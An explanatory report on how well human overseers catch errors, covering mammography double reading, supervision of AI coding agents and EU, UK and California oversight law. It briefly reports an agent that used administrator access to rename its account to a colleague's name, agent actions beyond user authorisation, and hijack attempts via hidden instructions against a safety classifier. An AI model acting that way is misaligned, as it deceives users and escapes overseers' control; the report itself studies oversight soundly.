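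Screening data also allow a rough test of whether two readers miss cancers independently. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reports that in Denmark the first reader caught 63.5% of cancers and the second 67.8%. If their misses were unrelated, at least one of them would have caught 88%. Arbitrators caught 91% of the cancers that reached them, so the whole process would have caught at least 80%, but it caught 74%. The most likely explanation is that the two readers missed many of the same cancers, perhaps because some tumours hardly show on a mammogram.

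Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account of what happens to disputes, in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. They studied 487,118 women in Norway's screening programme, where two radiologists independently score each woman's mammograms from 1 (normal) to 5. If either gives a 2 or more, the two discuss whether to recall her for further tests, and they consult a third if they can't agree. For 7.4% of the women, only one of the first two radiologists gave a 2 or more. After discussion, the radiologists decided against recall in about three quarters of these cases.

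The study also followed the dismissed women for two years, so we can use its counts to estimate the results other rules would have produced.

| If only one reader flags the scan | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Send her home | 10,970 | 2,327 |
| Discuss it (what Norway does) | 19,780 | 3,024 |
| Recall her | 46,788 | at most 3,364 |

Sending home every woman whose case was disputed would have missed 697 cancers, 23% of those that screening found. Recalling them all would have meant testing another 27,008 women to find at most 340 more cancers, or at least 79 women tested for each extra cancer found. The 340 is a maximum because some of those tumours may not have been visible yet or may have been in the other breast.

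A disagreement between reviewers can point to a missed problem even after a panel has dismissed it. Among women screened for cancer, those flagged by one reader but cleared after discussion had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer being found before the next screening, and 2.8 times the odds of one being found at the next screening, compared with women neither reader had flagged. An office that reviews AI decisions could likewise start with settled disputes when it rechecks old cases.

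Panels differ in how many disputed cases they recall. In an audit of one English service, third readers recalled 27% of 5,635 disputed cases, and 8.4% of the women recalled had cancer (Garnett, *Arbitration cancers*, 2011). In a smaller audit, panels recalled 38% of 815 disputed cases, and 12.8% of the women recalled had cancer (Robinson and Johnston, *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, 2024). If the second unit had only recalled women more readily, a smaller share of them should have had cancer, so the cases it received were probably more suspicious. It found only 40 cancers, however, so chance could also explain part of the gap. We can therefore learn little about a panel's judgement from its recall rate without also looking at which cases reached it.

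### Giving an AI one of the votes

Several studies have replaced one of the two human readers with an AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The 95% interval ran from no difference to 9% more, so one radiologist plus AI was at least not noticeably worse at finding cancers.

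Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader's verdict with that of a Google AI system on old scans from 45,602 women at two London centres. Pairs drawn from 22 human readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the share of cases going to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. Replacing the reader still saved an estimated 36% of reading time there, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

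After arbitration, the two arrangements performed about equally well. Two humans caught 48.0% of cancers and cleared 96.5% of healthy women, while a human and the AI caught 49.2% and cleared 96.8%. The catch rates look low because the cancers include those that surfaced up to 39 months later. Before arbitration, though, the AI had flagged many more of these later cancers, as the next table shows. The table's "Before" figures count a woman as recalled if either reader flagged her.

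| Share of women with cancer recalled | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at this screening | 100% | 93% | 99% | 92% |
| Cancer surfaced before the next screening | 15% | 6% | 32% | 9% |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 13% | 5.5% | 34% | 8% |

The arbiters overruled the AI's recall for 93 women who had cancer and 2,307 who didn't. They were usually right to do so, avoiding about 25 needless recalls for each cancer they missed. The researchers knew where the tumour was in 84 of the women with cancer. For 36 of them, the AI had marked only the wrong places, which gave the arbiters reason to doubt it. For another 24, it had marked only the tumour, and the arbiters still overruled it.

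An earlier evaluation of the same AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated replacing the second reader and estimated that detection would rise by 17.7%. With real arbiters, Warren and colleagues found a rise from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, which could easily be chance. The two studies used different groups of screening centres, which may account for some of the difference, and Warren's arbiters knew that their decisions wouldn't affect any patient's care. People can also reject a good argument from a source they don't quite trust, and by the end of the study 15 of the 21 readers surveyed said they only "somewhat trusted" the tool. The panel calculations above also leave out this kind of distrust, because they assume that votes are simply counted.

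The value of a panel's review may depend on who raised the dispute. In a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, consensus groups discussed 8,032 scans that the AI had tagged as normal, and only 20 of those women turned out to have cancer. Radiologists also accepted 1,077 of the AI's warnings about scans it had classified as suspicious, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. This comparison favors the AI because it includes only the warnings that a radiologist had already found convincing. Even so, an office could record who raised each dispute and check which ones are worth a panel's time.

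In a large Swedish trial called MASAI, AI software sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also gave the radiologists advice, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that this caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, and cleared the same share of healthy women. The trial can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the sorting. It also used only one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, as The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes. Still, the result is encouraging for offices that can't assign a panel to every case.

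### Why hardly any deadlocks can be a bad sign

Juries reach agreement far more often than independent reviewers would. Kalven and Zeisel reported in *The American Jury* (1966) that about 5.6% of juries failed to reach a verdict where the law required unanimity, and 3.1% where a large majority was enough. If twelve reviewers like Reviewer A each voted once without discussion, they would fail to agree on about 42% of cases. The comparison is loose because jurors face different questions, but discussion evidently settles most splits. Kalven and Zeisel also found that the side with the majority on the first ballot got its verdict about nine times in ten. That figure doesn't show how many jurors in the minority were persuaded and how many just gave in.

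Reviewers can also agree too readily if they see one another's verdicts. English screening software can hide the first reader's verdict from the second, and *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 1.1 million screenings with and without this blinding. When the first reader had asked for a recall, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the verdict was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. Showing the verdict therefore seems to have kept about one in seven of these disagreements from reaching an arbiter. When the first reader had not asked for a recall, seeing the verdict made almost no difference.

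The overall disagreement rate was 3.6% with blinding and 3.4% without, so a manager watching only that rate would have noticed very little. After arbitration, blinded reading led to slightly fewer recalls and about as many cancers found. But Cooper and colleagues didn't assign blinding at random. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though the second reader hadn't yet given a verdict, so the centres probably differed in other ways too.

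An office can check a suspiciously low deadlock rate by collecting sealed verdicts before any discussion. Three independent reviewers like Reviewer A would split on 141 of 1,000 cases. If the sealed verdicts split that often but the panel reports only five deadlocks, the reviewers are settling the rest in discussion, and the office should check whether they settle them correctly. If the sealed verdicts rarely split, the cases may be easy, or the reviewers may all be following the AI. The office can plant errors to find out which, because reviewers who follow the AI will miss the same ones.

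### What to record

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missed-quorum rate | Share of all cases that came up for decision with too few reviewers |
| Deadlock rate | Share of all cases that the panel couldn't settle, with missed quorums and split votes counted separately |
| Time to resolution | Time from the start of a deadlock to the final decision |
| Share settled by default | Share of deadlocks in which a standing rule or a deadline decided the case |
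| Accuracy of settled deadlocks | Share of settled deadlocks in which the final decision matches the reference answer |

An office should also record the first vote in every case. If it keeps only final decisions, a case that began two to one and ended unanimous looks the same as one where all three reviewers agreed from the start.

High overall accuracy in settling deadlocks can hide missed errors. In the unanimity example, letting the AI's decision stand gives the right result in 109 of the 141 deadlocks (77%) but lets all 32 errors through. A fourth reviewer with Reviewer A's usual rates would get 90% right and catch 22 of the 32. The office therefore needs separate figures for deadlocks where the AI was right and where it was wrong. It also shouldn't expect an arbiter to match an ordinary reviewer's scores, because the cases are harder. The Danish arbitrators cleared only 52.5% of the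 healthy women whose scans reached them, while first readers cleared 97.7% of all healthy women.

Time to resolution has to include cases that are still open. Otherwise, a panel that settles its easy disputes in a day and leaves the hard ones unresolved could report a median of one day, however long the people in the unresolved cases had been waiting.

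## What has been measured about people who supervise AI agents?

The overseer of an AI agent has to judge a sequence of actions rather than one decision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company that shows the difficulty. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply.

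An overseer could have stopped the agent at the renaming, at the misdirected message or at any point during the wait. The wait was the easiest problem to notice, but stopping the agent then would not have prevented the renaming. Someone who saw only the renaming might have thought it was routine administration.

People usually supervise agents in one of two ways. Either the agent asks a reviewer to approve or refuse each risky action before taking it, or it runs freely while a person watches or looks in occasionally and interrupts if something seems wrong. A person can correctly spot a problem but interrupt too late to prevent the damage, so measuring the second kind of oversight means recording when people interrupt as well as whether they do.

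### Approvals and interruptions in everyday use

Anthropic has published the most detailed usage data, which covers its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the company's February 2026 study of millions of interactions. New users gave Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

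Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't count steps that users refuse to approve, so its rise from 5% to 9% doesn't show that experienced users step in more often overall. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

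Many interruptions have little to do with danger. According to The Decoder, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had enough help to carry on alone.

The main figure for the approval arrangement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a company post from August 2026. Users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for an action, but reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Users may have become less careful between the two posts, the agent may have improved, or the company may have counted differently.

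The 97% also excludes actions that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

### Why an approval rate can't settle the matter

Anthropic may well be right that many users click through prompts without reading them, but the 97% approval rate it takes as a sign of this can't establish it. If one prompt in 1,000 deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, which is close to the 100% approved by a reviewer who never reads them.

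Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 prompts and refuses 30, which matches the 97% approval rate in Anthropic's data. The next table shows how good or bad that reviewer could be.

| Prompts that deserve refusal | Approval rate of a perfect reviewer | Best case with 30 refusals | Worst case with 30 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | Catches it, but refuses 29 others needlessly | Misses it |
| 30 | 97% | Catches all 30 | Misses all 30 |
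| 50 | 95% | Catches 30 and misses 20 | Misses all 50 |

If only one prompt in 1,000 deserves refusal, users who approve 97% of prompts are refusing too many. Users reject plans more often, which shows that they are willing to say no, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and someone may reject it just because they have changed their mind.

Judging the reviewers requires the base rate (here, the share of prompts that deserve refusal), the detection rate and the false intervention rate. It would also help to know how serious the missed actions were, how many actions ran without a prompt, and whether reviewers catch less as a session goes on.

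### Anthropic's comparison of people with an automated check

To measure detection, Anthropic planted dangerous commands as part of its case for auto mode. In this mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) decides whether actions may go ahead, and most prompts disappear. The company made it the default for Claude Code on several paid plans in August 2026. Anthropic says that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. These are the measures for which the post gives results:

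| Measure | Result | Compared with human reviewers? |
|---|---|---|
| One planted dangerous command for each of 1,053 paid testers | Testers caught 13.6%, the classifier 89% | Yes |
| Real sessions that safety monitoring had flagged | Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions | Yes |
| Artificial attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company | The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements | No |
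| Attempts by Trajectory Labs to hijack the agent through hidden instructions | None of 720 succeeded in auto mode | No |

Anthropic also mentions testing by its own staff but gives no figures for it. So readers can use the published numbers to compare people with the classifier on only two measures.

The tester study is the stronger of these two comparisons. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Adding the testers as a second check would therefore have raised the classifier's detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

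Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the vigilance decrement, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their d′ or tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or were just reluctant to refuse. The testers also had nothing to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. Developers guarding their own work might do better than 13.6%, but how much better is unknown.

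The comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety monitoring had flagged, and it may flag sessions in one mode more readily than in the other. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 6 of them seriously harmful, and monitoring flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The harm rates among flagged sessions would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic reports, even though the modes were equally safe.

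The attack tests can't fill this gap. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and promotes its auto mode partly by saying that business users who adopt it propose about 25% more code changes. Outsiders did some of the testing. A research vendor recorded the testers' decisions. Apollo ran a two-week pilot and Trajectory Labs did a commissioned evaluation, but both tested the classifier, not human reviewers. Anthropic cites no outside group that has repeated the comparison with people.

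Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier post. It tested the classifier on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and the classifier missed 17% of them. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. The company called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions at the time, so people do sometimes stop such actions themselves.

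The two posts are compatible if auto mode is better than clicking through prompts, as most people do, but worse than careful review. The tester study measured one group of paid testers who didn't know the code, and neither post reports a detection rate for careful reviewers. Even in the August post, Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

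### When should a reviewer interrupt?

Interruptions are harder to score than approvals, because an evaluator first has to decide when the reviewer should have stepped in. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tested whether people agree on this. Three annotators independently read a record of 56 actions by an AI agent fixing a bug in astronomy software. They marked where someone should have told the agent to pause, reconsider its approach or say what it was unsure about. The written instructions they shared said that interventions should be the exception.

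The annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was flagged by all three, and only six were flagged by two.

| Pair | Actions both flagged | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0.35 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.09 |
| B and C | 0 | −0.18 |

Agreement among the three annotators was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.047). On average, two annotators gave the same verdict on 73% of the actions, compared with about 71% expected by chance. They also disagreed about what to tell the agent. Annotator C used "say what you are unsure about" for 13 actions, while A and B used it for two each.

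The lack of any action that all three flagged is weak evidence on its own, because three people who picked 8, 6 and 15 actions at random would have an action in common only about one time in five. The alpha is more informative because it uses all the verdicts.

Exact matching is also a strict standard for timing. If one annotator would interrupt at action 42 and another at action 43, the effect on the agent might be the same, but the calculation counts this as two disagreements. A fairer test might count flags within a few actions of each other as a match, as long as it also recalculated how often random flags would match.

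Modgil worked alone and had only one labelled run, so the study shows that people can disagree badly about timing but doesn't establish how much they usually disagree. One annotator at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions, apparently because they misunderstood the task, and redid the work after a clearer briefing. Modgil later published an erratum about the paper's automated monitor, which estimated the agent's "frustration" and could not register recovery. The erratum doesn't affect the annotators' results, because their verdicts didn't involve the monitor.

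Two annotators can also have good reasons for picking different steps. Wang and colleagues had an AI model, Claude, read 95 failed agent runs and identify the earliest mistake that led to each failure. People had already labelled the step with the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude chose the same step in 40 of these, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, the agent's plan usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent acted on it at the step people had labelled.

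In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, which an attentive overseer might have noticed. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7. However, no person has yet checked a sample of Claude's annotations. Evidence that is obvious to someone reading a failed run afterwards may also be much less obvious to someone watching it live.

### Confidence without detection

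*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study of 36 people supervising a coding agent. Each participant completed several programming tasks with the agent's help. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a defect that failed the automatic checks, and sometimes a silent defect that passed them.

Participants readily noticed faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and others had the evidence but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 other people, one AI user said they did not look at much of what the agent does "unless it is not working".

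This makes activity a poor measure of oversight. A log can show that a reviewer opened the files, ran the program and spent ten minutes on it, even if none of those checks could have revealed the fault. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish how vigilant people feel, how vigilantly they act and whether they catch the problem. An organisation that wants to measure whether its reviewers catch problems should plant defects that trigger no warning, because defects that do trigger one will make the reviewers look better than they are.

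### Three decisions instead of hundreds

An organisation can also ask people for a few larger decisions instead of many small ones. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tried this with AI agents that carry out a social-science study from research question to finished paper. In one version, a person had to approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final publication. That version also used fixed, repeatable code to prepare and analyse the data. In the other, the AI wrote the code and nobody intervened.

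The experiment had 280 runs, 200 of them in the main comparison. Three experts judged every run without knowing which version they were assessing, and agreement between pairs of experts had an average kappa of 0.67. They found critical failures in 72% of the runs without human decisions and 16% of the runs with human decisions.

The 16% depends on an unusual way of counting. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the person refused to publish a study because of a serious flaw, since the flawed study went no further. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad research out of print. But a person who refused every study would have a failure rate of 0%, and the failure rate doesn't measure how many sound studies people stopped.

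The separate ratings better show how much usable research the runs produced. The experts found the method for establishing cause and effect credible in only 65 of the 100 runs with human decisions. So at least 19 runs without a credible method were not counted as failures, presumably because a person stopped them. At most 65% of the runs with human decisions produced a sound study, compared with 28% of the other runs. That is a large improvement, but smaller than the drop in failures from 72% to 16%.

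The blinding may also have been incomplete, because only records from the version with human decisions could end in a refusal to publish.

People can't take all the credit for the improvement, since the fixed code changed too. In a further 80 runs, Zhu and colleagues varied the two features separately:

| | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% failed | 35% failed |
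| AI-written code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Each cell has only 20 runs. With the rows pooled, 13 of 40 runs failed with human decisions and 21 of 40 failed without them, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The human decisions probably helped, but these runs can't show by how much. Zhu and colleagues also didn't measure how long people spent on each decision or whether different people would have made the same one.

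### How much review does an agent need?

Two equally accurate agents can need very different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale AI, tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases, each a question about a patient's medical record. Each agent also stated how confident it was, and a rule determined which cases went to a clinician. The researchers chose the rule that required the least review among those that seemed to reach a target accuracy, then tested it on new cases.

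On its own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching the 76% target required human review of 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5, so clinicians would have to read 96 more cases per 1,000 with GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5's confidence was presumably a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

The amount of review needed also depends on the reviewers, and Chatrath and colleagues include a model of human oversight among the inputs to their method. The table gives a rough calculation of how much the reviewers can matter. It lists the share of cases the office would have to review to reach 76% accuracy on average, assuming the agent is right 72.5% of the time, the office picks cases at random, and reviewers correct every error they catch.

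| Reviewer | Detection rate | False intervention rate | Share of cases to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 0% | 13% |
| Reviewer A | 70% | 4% | 21% |
| Reviewer B | 90% | 20% | 34% |
| Reviewer who catches as little as Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 0% | 94% |

Sending reviewers the least certain cases should lower these shares, while requiring statistical evidence that the target is met, as Chatrath and colleagues do, raises them. Clinicians reading patient records may be far more careful than paid testers working through prompts, but an office that plans to have people review 30% of cases without measuring its own reviewers is guessing how accurate they are.

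## Does any law require human reviewers to be tested?

The main laws on human oversight of AI set no minimum detection rate for reviewers and don't require anyone to test them with planted errors. Under these laws, organisations should choose suitable people and let them disagree with the system. By contrast, EU rules require X-ray screeners at many airports to reach a minimum detection rate, which shows that rules can require such tests.

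| Law | Status in October 2026 | What it requires of the human check | Explicit test of reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Competence, training, authority, and the means to understand, override and stop the system | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | In force since 2018 | A human role that is more than a token | No |
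| UK data protection law | Rewritten by a 2025 Act | "Meaningful human involvement" | No, but guidance asks for records of overrides |
| California's privacy regulations | Rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027 | Someone who can interpret the output, reviews it and has authority to change the decision | No |

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or score people for credit. It binds the provider, the company that develops the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lists five things that overseers must be in a position to do. An office could test all five:

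| What overseers must be able to do | How an office could test it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions | Make errors gradually more frequent in a practice queue and see when reviewers report a problem |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Compare reviewers who see the AI's verdict with reviewers who don't |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask reviewers what sample outputs mean |
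| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Plant errors and check that overrides take effect |
| Stop the system safely | Run a drill and time it |

The Article doesn't explicitly require any of these tests. The provider has to supply a system that enables people to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". A clear manual and a working stop button might satisfy that, even if none of the customer's staff read the manual.

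The wording on automation bias is especially weak, because overseers only have to be able "to remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to put a notice in the instructions. A reviewer could remember the notice and still follow wrong advice from the AI system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". Some read this strictly, arguing that someone has to check whether the measures against automation bias work. If the courts agreed, the existing text would already require some kind of evaluation. But the Article doesn't apply yet, so its meaning remains open.

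The Act requires an accuracy figure for AI systems but not for their overseers. It defines the "performance of an AI system" as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider's technical documentation must also state the system's expected accuracy, overall and for particular groups of people. A buyer may therefore learn that a system is right 95% of the time without learning whether the people checking it catch any of its errors.

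For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer (the organisation using the system) acts on it. In the terms used for panels, this is unanimity with a default of blocking. It guards against acting on false matches but can't recover a real match that the system missed.

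The text doesn't specify whether "separately" means that the second person must not see the first one's verdict. It also sets no limit on how many false matches a pair may confirm. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could get someone arrested or turned away.

### Article 26 and the new dates

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also take suitable measures to use the system according to its instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work (European Commission, *Article 26*). These duties concern staffing and procedure, and an organisation could document its compliance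 with all of them without knowing its reviewers' detection rate.

Formal authority to override an algorithm can mean very little in practice. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's employment service used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups for different levels of support. Client advisers could override it, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An inspector who read only the advisers' job descriptions would have seen their power to intervene but not these obstacles.

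Another problem with the split between Articles 14 and 26 is that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that tiredness, workload and the working environment all contribute to this bias, and that the deployer controls much of this. They think Article 26 should cover automation bias too, since nobody can judge what training is "necessary" without knowing what it has to prevent. Their view is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't state it.

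No one has to comply with either Article yet. The law that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Under the amended dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

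Some systems will be exempt even then. A provider can decide for itself that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support people can still sway them. Article 14 wouldn't apply to such a system, so its provider wouldn't have to warn anyone about automation bias.

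### When does a decision count as human?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Even where exceptions apply, as they do for some contracts, people can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Organisations therefore have a reason to show that a human took part. European regulators' 2018 guidelines add that this person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that token involvement is not enough.

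In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice looked at credit scores that lenders used to decide on loans. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret the judgment to mean that a decision counts as automated if the score was decisive, even if a person had real power to decide otherwise. A bank could therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

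Whether a score was decisive depends partly on what people would have decided without it, which can't be learned from how often they followed it. The EDPS cites an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If officers would have reached the same answer in 94% of cases without seeing the recommendation, the system had little influence on them. If they would have done so in only 60%, it settled many cases. Hiding the recommendation from a random group of officers would show which is closer to the truth, but Article 22 doesn't require anyone to do so.

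The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for this. Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, reviewers need a manageable caseload and the authority to overrule the system, and organisations should record how often and why reviewers accept or reject its output. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and the organisation can't show that they assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as automated.

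This guidance, which the regulator put under review when the Act passed, comes closest of the four to calling for evidence of what reviewers do. But override logs, like approval rates for AI agents, record what reviewers did without showing whether they were right.

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. They don't cover a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. It would be easy to test whether the person can interpret the output, but the regulations don't require this. They also don't require evidence that the person's review ever improves a decision.

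### Will technical standards fill the gap?

Any pass mark for overseers would most likely appear in the harmonised standards, which translate the AI Act's general requirements into technical specifications. These standards were still in preparation when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in 2025. The European standards bodies have been working on one that covers human oversight, but it is unclear whether the final version will contain a numerical test.

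Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect little support for requiring such costly tests for every high-risk system. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist of the bias's causes and remedies, which psychologists would verify against current research. The checklist would probably improve working conditions, but it would not show whether a particular team catches errors.

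*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) mentions ISO/IEC 42105, international guidelines on human oversight for organisations of all kinds, which were then in development. Guidelines normally give advice, so even a numerical target in them wouldn't bind anyone unless a law or contract adopted it.

In the meantime, some providers are writing their own compliance questions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a checklist, developed with an Italian bank, for collecting evidence of compliance with Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. The paper also describes a problem that testing reviewers wouldn't solve. A provider that builds on another company's closed model may not get the technical information it needs, and its customers' staff may then struggle to oversee the resulting system.

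### Should the law require proof?

In his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green made the best-known case for requiring proof that human oversight works. He argued that people often can't do what oversight policies expect of them, and that such policies can make flawed algorithms look acceptable. He therefore proposed that government bodies should have to show evidence that their planned form of oversight works, and then get public approval, before using an algorithm. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, under which a human check counts as a safeguard until somebody shows that it failed.

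An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, recommends including randomised trials of oversight in the conformity assessment, the process that shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. If the trials reveal biases that overseers can't prevent, the article says, organisations shouldn't use the system in its current form. It also says the law should acknowledge that oversight can't always work. Its example is the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, which alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for any level of competence or authority to help.

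The most obvious objection is how much work testing takes. Suppose human review cuts an AI system's error rate from 5% to 3%. A trial would need about 1,500 decisions with review and another 1,500 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At ten minutes a file, the reviewing alone would take one person about seven weeks, and establishing the right answers for all 3,000 decisions could take much longer.

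A large bank could afford to test its reviewers more easily than a small employer could. The provider could run one trial for all its customers, but reviewers who do well in that trial may do badly in an office that gives them twice the caseload. A sensible compromise would be for the provider to run a full trial and for each large deployer to test its own reviewers with a small number of planted errors.

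The lack of reference answers is a harder problem. Planted errors work when everyone agrees that a decision is wrong, but questions of fairness and discretion often leave room for disagreement. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a court's judgment has no right answer outside the legal process, so only another legal procedure can assess it. Tests can still show whether judges are consistent, or whether they change their minds after seeing a score, but not whether a contested sentence was correct.

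A test's result also depends on what it counts as failure. The AI Act names automation bias but not the opposite fault, rejecting good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this omission may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as people keep control, and warn that it could encourage providers to push overseers to overcorrect. If a test counted only missed errors, Reviewer B would score better than Reviewer A, despite leaving 195 errors in a caseload where the AI alone made 50.

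### Why it is hard to prove bias afterwards

If the law doesn't require tests in advance, people who suffer harm have to show afterwards that the overseer failed. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this is difficult because one decision is rarely enough to show automation bias, since establishing a psychological bias usually takes many decisions. They add that re-running the process as an experiment would probably cost too much.

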